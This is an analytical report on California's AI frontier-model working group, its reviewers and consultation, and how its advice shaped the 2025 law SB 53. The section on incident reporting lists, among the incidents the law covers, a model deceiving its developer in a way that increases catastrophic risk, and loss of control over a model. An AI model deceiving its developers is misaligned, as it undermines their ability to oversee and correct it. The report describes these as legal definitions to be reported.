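The co-leads wrote that the reviewers' fields were computer science, economics, engineering, information, law and public policy. Going by the posts in the final report, law was the largest group. Eight reviewers were at law schools, and Mulligan also had a post at Berkeley's center for law and technology. Six worked at public policy schools or policy research centers, and four in computer science or AI research. Nobody was listed under an economics or life-science department, although biological weapons were among the gravest risks in the draft. This mix suited a document that was mostly about legal tools such as whistleblower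 protection and safe harbors, but it was less suited to checking claims about what a model could teach a novice about pathogens.

Some reviewers had worked in government. Napolitano had been governor of Arizona and U.S. secretary of homeland security, and Patil had been the White House's chief data scientist.

### Where the reviewers stood on SB 1047

At least three reviewers had taken a public side on the vetoed bill, SB 1047. TIME reported that on 7 August 2024 Bengio and Lessig signed a letter with Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell that called the bill the "bare minimum for effective regulation of this technology". Stoica had argued against it, according to SiliconANGLE. The reviewers were therefore more balanced than the co-leads, of whom only Li had taken a position, against the bill.

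Narayanan, Stoica and 15 other researchers had also signed a short paper, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024), on 24 September 2024, five days before the veto. The signatories included Li, Ho, Liang, Song and Bommasani, who all later co-wrote the working group's report. The paper neither supported nor opposed SB 1047. It cited the dispute over the bill as a sign that researchers did not agree on what counts as evidence, and argued that "highly committal policy" should meet a high evidentiary standard. Newsom made a similar argument in his veto message.

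The paper also contained much of the draft in outline. It recommended more transparency from developers, adverse event reporting, and attention to marginal risk, and it found "no solid evidence" behind existing compute thresholds. Whistleblower protection is the working group's clearest addition. A governor who asks experts for advice should expect them to have views already, but the overlap means that reviewers and commenters were responding to a position that several members of the group had held before Newsom asked for their advice. This probably limited how much consultation could change the text.

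Bommasani, Arora and colleagues also wanted a more open process, with a series of meetings that would bring together many positions and institutions, and research groups that included policymakers and industry representatives. The meetings would work toward a "blueprint" that matched possible developments in AI, such as a new dangerous capability, to policy responses. The working group produced no such blueprint, and its named participants were a much narrower set of people.

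### Brundage, Elliott and the reviewers' company ties

The two reviewers without an affiliation were Brundage and Elliott. Brundage worked on policy at OpenAI until October 2024, when he left to work independently, less than five months before the draft came out. Stanford HAI's program for the May 2024 summit lists Elliott as Governor Newsom's deputy chief of staff.

The final report does not make clear whether Elliott still had that job when he read the draft. If he did, the governor's office had a chance to comment before the public saw the text; if not, a recent senior aide did. Neither would be improper, since Newsom would reasonably want advice his staff could use. But Elliott is the only person from the governor's circle known to have reviewed the draft, and the acknowledgments do not identify him as such.

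Two other reviewers had notable company ties. Toner sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023. Stoica co-founded Databricks, a software company that sells AI tools and has built its own models. The final report lists only his Berkeley posts, and it also omits Li's start-up, World Labs.

These ties may explain why descriptions of the group varied. Fortune (2024) called it "a task force of researchers", KQED wrote of "industry experts", and Anthropic (2025), endorsing SB 53, wrote of "academics and industry experts". Fortune's description fits the published names best. Some reviewers knew AI companies well, but none took part as a company's representative.

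### Groups with nobody on the list

No author or reviewer is listed as affiliated with an AI company, a labor union, a consumer or civil-rights group, the legislature or a state agency.

The lack of state officials is the hardest omission to explain, because they would have to carry out the advice. Adverse event reporting, for example, needs an agency with the staff to read the reports and follow up on them. Several commenters later doubted that California had the expertise to regulate AI, and a few doubted that it could manage meaningful oversight. An official who already ran a reporting system could have addressed these concerns before the draft came out. Napolitano and Patil had relevant experience, but in the federal government.

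The other groups could use the comment form, and many in industry and civil society did. The Greenlining Institute, the Center for Democracy & Technology and the AI Alliance published their comments. Anthropic posted a response the week the draft came out, and Fathom (2025), an AI policy organization, posted one on 1 April, though it is unclear whether either also used the form. The group did receive arguments favorable to companies. According to Bommasani and colleagues, some commenters said that AI developers had been more cooperative than tobacco and fossil fuel companies. Others wanted some disclosures kept from the public, or more attention to the drawbacks of transparency.

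The reviewers probably had more influence than the people who commented through the form. The co-leads chose the reviewers and gave them the text while it could still be changed without anyone noticing, whereas commenters saw a finished draft that the governor had announced and the press had covered. Nobody outside the group can measure the difference, because the group published neither the reviewers' remarks nor the changes that followed from them. Being listed as a reviewer also doesn't imply approval of the report, since Bengio and Stoica are unlikely to have wanted the same law.

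No union is among the organizations whose comments are public, although one may have written privately. Unions had taken part in the state's earlier work with the same universities. The program for the May 2024 summit included Sara Flocks, the legislative director of the California Labor Federation, and Catherine Bracy, the chief executive of TechEquity Collaborative, an advocacy group. Besides Li and Chayes, three speakers at that summit later worked on the report, Ho as a senior adviser and Patil and Elliott as reviewers. The co-leads, or whoever chose the contributors, kept academic and government contacts from the summit, but Flocks and Bracy do not appear in the report.

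### The separate track for labor

On the day of the veto, Newsom promised to have academics bring unions and companies together, and the Office of the Governor of California said this would take effect "immediately". The office also promised to keep working with public-sector unions on the state's purchases of AI.

It is unclear whether the administration ever held this convening. In June 2025 the California Governor's Office listed the state's main AI efforts in its release on the final report. The list included a partnership with Nvidia to train students, educators and workers, which Newsom had signed a month before he made the promise, but no meeting between unions and companies. The closest later step came in December 2025, when the governor's new California Innovation Council first met. One of its four working groups covers technology, economic development and workforce, and the California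 Governor's Office (2025) put the state's labor agency in joint charge of it. It is uncertain whether the council grew out of the 2024 promise, and it first met more than 14 months after Newsom had promised to act "immediately."

The split affected the working group's report, which left out the future of work as outside the governor's request. When commenters raised the subject anyway, the group listed their comments among topics for further study. A union with concerns about AI at work would have had good reason to think the report was the wrong place to raise them, and no obvious alternative.

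### Workshops and private meetings

In December 2024, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models suggested it might hold workshops and sessions. No agenda, attendance list or participant's account of any has come to light, and the final report does not mention them. The group probably never held them, since they would have strengthened its case for having listened widely and the governor's staff would have had good reason to mention them. It could have held small or informal ones without publicizing them, because it very probably fell outside the state's open-meeting law and so did not have to announce any.

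Evidence about private meetings is just as scarce. On the day of the veto, Google said it looked forward to working with the governor's initiative on "creating appropriate safeguards", but OpenAI told Axios that it wanted to work with Newsom and lawmakers in "well-defined areas of public interest" such as deepfakes and child safety, which are not frontier-model questions. No public document shows whether either company spoke to the co-leads afterwards, or whether legislators did. According to CalMatters, Senator Wiener invited "all relevant stakeholders" to talk to his office after the draft appeared, but about his own bill, SB 53, rather than the working group's report.

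The co-leads' institutions had regular contact with both officials and companies. In its annual report for 2024–25, Stanford HAI (2025) described work with California's executive and legislative offices, including events in Sacramento to present its AI Index, a yearly collection of data on the field. It also reported hosting more than 75 industry visits and funding more than 50 new research projects through a program for company affiliates. None of this is known to be connected to the working group, but it suggests how easily people could have discussed the draft without regarding the conversation as a meeting of the group. The institute also listed its contribution to the California report among the year's achievements, although the report's disclaimer had distanced the institutions from it.

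The public cannot tell whether the co-leads met company staff, lawmakers or the governor's aides while they were writing. It also cannot tell what the 24 reviewers advised, how the co-leads picked them, or whether anyone asked to take part and was refused.

### For and against a small academic group

A small group of scholars has clear advantages in speed and expertise. Li, Cuéllar and Chayes published a draft less than six months after the governor's request, although the authors had other jobs. A panel representing every interest might have taken that long to choose its members. The authors and reviewers included leading researchers on AI and AI law.

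Keeping away from lobbyists was another advantage. Facebook and Google together spent nearly $800,000 in the first half of 2024 lobbying the legislature, the governor's office and state agencies about SB 1047 and dozens of other policies, the Los Angeles Times reported. Industry lobbied Newsom's office heavily while he was deciding whether to sign the bill, according to KQED. Wiener had worked with technology companies on SB 1047, and Gary Marcus, a scientist and critic of generative AI, thought the result was "watered down". His complaint is a fair warning about what can happen when companies help write the rules that govern them. Newsom vetoed the bill despite the wide consultation.

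The argument about lobbying is weaker than it looks, however. The $800,000 figure is public because California requires companies to report what they spend on lobbying officials, but a company that made its case to a professor on the working group would probably have had nothing to report. An academic group may well face less pressure from industry, but outsiders are less likely to see any pressure it does face. Li and Stoica also had companies of their own, so choosing academics did not keep commercial interests out.

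Expertise is a strong reason to let scholars describe what AI models can do, but a weaker reason to let them alone decide which harms the state should count first, because that depends on whose problems matter most. The group made such a choice when it advised starting with a narrow definition of an adverse event. The Greenlining Institute had argued for a system that would detect many small harms to people of color. Its letter proposed workshops where agencies, residents, advocates and experts would define success and weigh tradeoffs together. It cited DEF CON 31, a 2023 conference where hackers, researchers and members of civil society quickly found serious weaknesses in generative models. That example is better evidence that outsiders can find faults in a model than that they can help write policy. The proposal is still sensible, and it resembles the sessions the co-leads had suggested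 in December.

### The European Union's code of practice

The European Union ran a much more open process at almost the same time. Its AI Act called for a code of practice to show developers of general-purpose models how to comply with the law. Drafting began with an online meeting of nearly 1,000 participants on 30 September 2024, the day after Newsom's veto, and ended on 10 July 2025, three weeks after the California report came out. According to the European Commission, 13 independent experts wrote the code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, including developers, small firms, academics, copyright holders and civil-society organizations. An earlier consultation had drawn almost 430 submissions, compared with just over 60 in California, and the experts published three drafts for comment, while the working group published one.

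Bommasani and Anka Reuel, who helped write the California report, and Bengio and Anderljung, who reviewed it, were among the 13 European chairs and vice-chairs. They had experience with wide consultation, so the narrower process in California more likely reflects how the governor and the co-leads set up the project.

The comparison is imperfect because companies would have to decide whether to sign the European code, so its drafters needed them to take part, and the Commission had permanent staff to organize the meetings. The working group was writing advice that no one had to follow. Open consultation also did not end the disputes in Brussels. The code came out more than two months late, and campaigners complained that the large developers had been given their own workshops. Still, the European process took only a few weeks longer than California's. The need for speed can explain why the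 working group did not consult 1,000 people, but not why the co-leads apparently held no workshops in nine months.

### "Robust public participation"

When the final report came out, the California Governor's Office announced that it had "incorporated robust public participation in the drafting process", but "robust" is too strong. The only evidence in the announcement is the feedback on the March draft. Members of the public did take part, and the group made real changes afterwards, such as the passage on free speech. But the public had one chance to comment, over three weeks, on a text whose structure was already fixed, and more than 60 submissions is a modest number in a state of about 39 million people.

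The co-leads introduced the form as a way to gather input from "a wide range of expertise", a fairly accurate description of a consultation of specialists. Ordinary Californians appear in the report mainly through the 2023 survey of 1,500 residents. Respondents' worries included jobs and the economy, which the working group had left to the separate process for labor.

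## From the report to the 2025 law, SB 53

Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, ten weeks before the working group published its draft report, so the bill did not start with the group's advice. By the spring its two main parts were whistleblower protections and the CalCompute public computing cluster, both of which Wiener had carried over from SB 1047. He said in March that he might add some of the draft's recommendations, but he waited for the final report before making the largest additions.

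### How the bill grew and then shrank

LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), a record of the bill's votes and amendments, shows that two Senate committees approved the early version 13 to 0 and the full Senate passed it 37 to 0 on 28 May. That version did not require any company to publish a safety plan or report an incident.

On 8 July, three weeks after the final report, Wiener amended the bill to add those duties. Developers of the largest models would have to publish a safety and security protocol, publish a report on each new model, and tell the Attorney General about serious incidents. Encode AI (2025), one of the bill's sponsors, said the next day that the changes would "codify" the working group's recommendations.

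The Assembly privacy committee added more provisions on 16 July. Its staff analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), said the additions incorporated further recommendations from the report. From 2030, outside auditors would check each year whether developers were following their own protocols, and the delay would give an auditing industry time to develop. Developers would have 24 hours to report an incident that posed an imminent threat. The committee also exempted companies with less than $100 million in annual revenue, even though the working group had warned against thresholds based on company size.

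In early September Wiener cut the bill back. A second staff analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), written for a hearing on 11 September, lists changes made "to address opposition concerns". He dropped the audits, raised the revenue threshold to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and took contractors out of the whistleblower protections. The Attorney General could no longer change by regulation which developers the law would cover. Companies would send the state confidential summaries of their risk assessments for models they used internally, instead of publishing the assessments.

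While some changes weakened the bill, others strengthened it. Companies below the revenue threshold now had to publish a short report on each new frontier model. The casualty threshold for a "catastrophic risk" had also fallen since early July, from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50.

The Assembly passed the bill by 59 to 7 on 12 September, and the Senate accepted the amendments by 29 to 8 the next day. Nobody had voted against the bill in May, before it placed transparency duties on developers. Newsom signed it on 29 September.

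### The report's advice and the enacted text

The table compares the group's final advice with the text of SB 53 in AGORA, an archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Section numbers beginning with 22757 are from California's Business and Professions Code.

| Subject | Working group's advice | SB 53 as enacted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety frameworks | Developers should tell the public more about risks, security, testing, training data and use after release | Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and summarize their risk assessments when they release a model (§22757.12) | Adopted for risks, security and testing; left out for training data and use after release |
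| Incident reporting | Compulsory for developers, voluntary for users, with a narrow definition at first | Compulsory for developers, within 15 days or 24 hours; voluntary for the public (§22757.13) | Adopted, but no agency can widen the definition |
| Whistleblower protection | Consider protecting reports of dangers that break no law, and people who are not employees | Protects reports of catastrophic dangers, but only by employees who work on the relevant risks (Labor Code §§1107–1107.2) | Altered |
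| Third-party evaluation | Protect independent researchers who test models from bans and lawsuits | Large developers must describe how they use outside assessors (§22757.12(a)(5) and (c)(2)(C)) | Left out, apart from disclosure |
| Thresholds | Do not use training compute alone; be wary of company size; allow the measure itself to change | 10^26 operations, plus $500 million in revenue for the fuller duties; yearly recommendations to the Legislature (§§22757.11 and 22757.14) | Altered |

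SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework explaining how it decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, and how it protects the model from theft. The company must comply with its framework, and the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation. This closes a gap the working group had pointed out, since it had not been illegal for a company to break its own safety policy. The law does not set how safe a model must be, so a developer could still comply by following a weak framework. If a developer makes a material change to its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and explain the change.

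The Legislature adopted the working group's design for incident reporting but defined an incident very narrowly. Three of the four reportable kinds involve actual harm: theft of or tampering with a model that leads to death or injury, loss of control with the same result, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The July version counted any theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), even if nobody was hurt. Under the enacted version, a company might not have to report such a theft until someone was injured.

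Bommasani and colleagues wanted agencies to widen the narrow initial definition as new dangers appeared, but the Legislature gave no agency that power. The yearly review it created covers only the definitions of models and developers.

The whistleblower section goes beyond the group's advice by barring contracts that would stop a covered employee from reporting, a subject the working group had deliberately avoided. It lets employees report a specific and substantial danger to the Attorney General even if the company has broken no law. But it is narrower than the group's advice in covering only employees responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed the same danger would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of lawbreaking. The committee's staff pointed out that auditors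 and red-teamers, people who attack a model to find its flaws, lost their protection when Wiener removed contractors from its coverage.

SB 53 falls furthest short of the report's advice on third-party evaluation. The working group's main proposal on this subject was a safe harbor for researchers who test models without the developer's permission, and the law has none. The committee's staff treated the dropped audit requirement as the departure from the report, which is only partly right. The group's own definition counts an auditor paid by the developer as a contractor, and the audits would have checked compliance with a company's protocol instead of testing the model afresh. The report's motto was "trust but verify", and under SB 53 verification depends mostly on employees who come forward and on the Attorney General.

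### Compute and revenue

SB 53 relies most heavily on training compute, a measure that the working group said "should not be used alone". Only training compute determines who is a "frontier developer", and every frontier developer must publish a basic report on each new model, report incidents and follow the whistleblower rules. The count includes compute used after the first training run for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward). It excludes inference, and the group distrusted compute thresholds partly because they leave inference out.

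The Legislature added the revenue test for the heavier duties. This formally follows the working group's advice not to use compute alone, but revenue is a measure of how easily a company can pay for compliance and a poor guide to how dangerous its model is. The working group had also warned that size tests could cover big companies that were only experimenting with AI. The compute test largely prevents this, because a bank or retailer that trains no enormous model is outside the law whatever its revenue. But a small company with a powerful model is still exempt from the heavier duties.

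The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations, which opposed the bill, quoted the working group's warning about basing rules on developer size in a joint letter and asked that the bill "focus on model risk, not developer size". This was a sound reading of the report, although such an amendment would have put heavier duties on more companies. The letter is less fair in citing the group to argue against the bill's confidential risk summaries. The passage it quotes advises care in publishing specific vulnerabilities, and the group thought companies could give sensitive commercial information to the government at little risk if officials kept it secure.

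At the September hearing, transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), Assemblymember Diane Dixon asked about dangerous actors with less than $500 million. Wiener replied that he did not want to place the same obligations on start-ups as on Google, Meta or OpenAI. He could claim some support from the report, in which the working group had accepted revenue thresholds for laws meant to encourage start-ups. In the statute's findings, the Legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future and that "additional legislation may be needed".

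### How much influence did the working group have?

Newsom and Wiener both credited the group, but in different words. The California Governor's Office wrote that the law "builds on" the report's recommendations. Wiener told the committee that he had incorporated "aspects" of the report, while his office wrote in a press release, *What They Are Saying*, that the bill "enacts recommendations of" the group. The co-leads were more careful than Wiener's office, saying the law "moves us towards" their principles.

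The statute is better evidence than any of these statements. Its opening findings name the working group and repeat word for word one of the report's eight principles, on aligning incentives to protect consumers and reward good safety practice. Findings impose no duties, so their wording alone might be a courtesy to the governor. But when the Department of Technology reviews the thresholds, it must consider how early a developer can tell whether the law covers it, how complicated that is to determine, and whether outsiders can check the determination. The working group's report lists the same three considerations in the same order. The provision for incident reports from the public probably also came from the report, because SB 1047 had required such reports only from developers.

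Much of the rest of SB 53 comes from SB 1047, which already had the published safety protocol, whistleblower protection, incident reports and the threshold of 10^26 operations. CalCompute, a public computing cluster, also came from that bill rather than the report, which listed computing power for researchers among subjects for later study. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action told the committee that the Little Hoover Commission, a state oversight body, had made such a cluster its top recommendation on AI.

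New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in 2025 without a panel like California's, and that bill also required safety frameworks, incident reports and whistleblower protection. According to the committee's September analysis, unlike the RAISE Act, SB 53 required a report on each released model, an internal channel for employees' warnings, and a yearly review of definitions. The staff traced the first two to the working group, and the third matches the group's advice on updating thresholds. The comparison is imperfect because New York's lawmakers could read both SB 1047 and the California draft, but it suggests that California could have written a similar law without the group.

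SB 53 also drew on the companies' own practices. The Legislature found that the major developers had already "voluntarily established" safety frameworks as an industry best practice. Anthropic told the committee that the bill would formalize what it and other companies, including Google DeepMind and OpenAI, already did. This probably explains why the September amendments kept published frameworks but dropped audits, which would have been new. Jessica Newman, who had reviewed the group's draft, described the bill as "building on AI companies' voluntary commitments" when she endorsed it. She expected it to produce public information that would reveal threats in time. The legal obligation still matters because, as Anthropic argued, a company can abandon a voluntary commitment under competitive pressure.

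Bargaining decided most of the final details. Adam Billen of Encode testified that the last amendments came from negotiations with the governor's administration and other interested parties, and that they brought the bill closer to the group's recommendations. The new duties for smaller developers did, but the higher revenue threshold and the Attorney General's loss of power to update definitions did not, and the end of the audits also moved the bill away from the group's emphasis on outside checks. The Chamber of Commerce still opposed the bill unless Wiener amended it, and he did not grant its request for 60 days to correct violations before penalties applied.

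Organizations with no one among the working group's authors or reviewers also took part in the legislative process. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) lists the California Federation of Labor Unions, SEIU California, and the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy among the bill's supporters. The chair of the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy had criticized the March draft as an invitation to wait.

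The group probably had its greatest effect on Newsom's willingness to sign, since he could now cite a study by his own experts, but that effect is the hardest to measure. He might have signed SB 53 without any report. It was much milder than SB 1047, with no ban on releasing dangerous models and no required shutdown ability, and his staff had helped settle its terms. In March, MultiState had guessed that the group's draft report marked the most regulation he would accept. The law went less far than the draft on outside testing but further on penalties, which the group had not proposed.

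### Since the signing

The California Department of Technology must send the Legislature its first recommendations on SB 53's definitions by 1 January 2027. In 2026 it invited comments on what should count as a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. Anyone could respond before 1 June. The department warned that it might publish every response with the sender's name, whereas the working group had promised confidentiality.

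Any change to the thresholds will still need a new bill. The department must also align its proposals with a federal definition, if one exists and suits the purposes of the law. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services and the Attorney General must publish anonymized yearly summaries of incident and whistleblower reports.

The state's capacity to do this work is uncertain. California's Department of Justice estimated that it would need eight positions and about $2 million a year to run an earlier version of the reporting system, in which developers reported to the Attorney General. Wiener moved the reports to the Office of Emergency Services, and the bill appropriated no money. CalCompute cannot begin until the Legislature funds it.

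No later state assignment for the working group is known. In its call for comments, the Department of Technology invited academics in general and did not mention the group or its members. However, the governor's staff still cited the report in 2026.

Federal action can still limit SB 53. The Senate's vote against the moratorium in July 2025 removed one threat before the bill passed, but section 5 of the act provides that it does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. If the federal government adopts incident-reporting standards at least as strict as California's, the Office of Emergency Services may let developers follow those instead, which fits the working group's advice on aligning rules across governments. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Newsom called the law a blueprint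 for other states when he signed it. In 2026 state agencies were still carrying it out, and developers could file incident reports with the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, part of the Office of Emergency Services.
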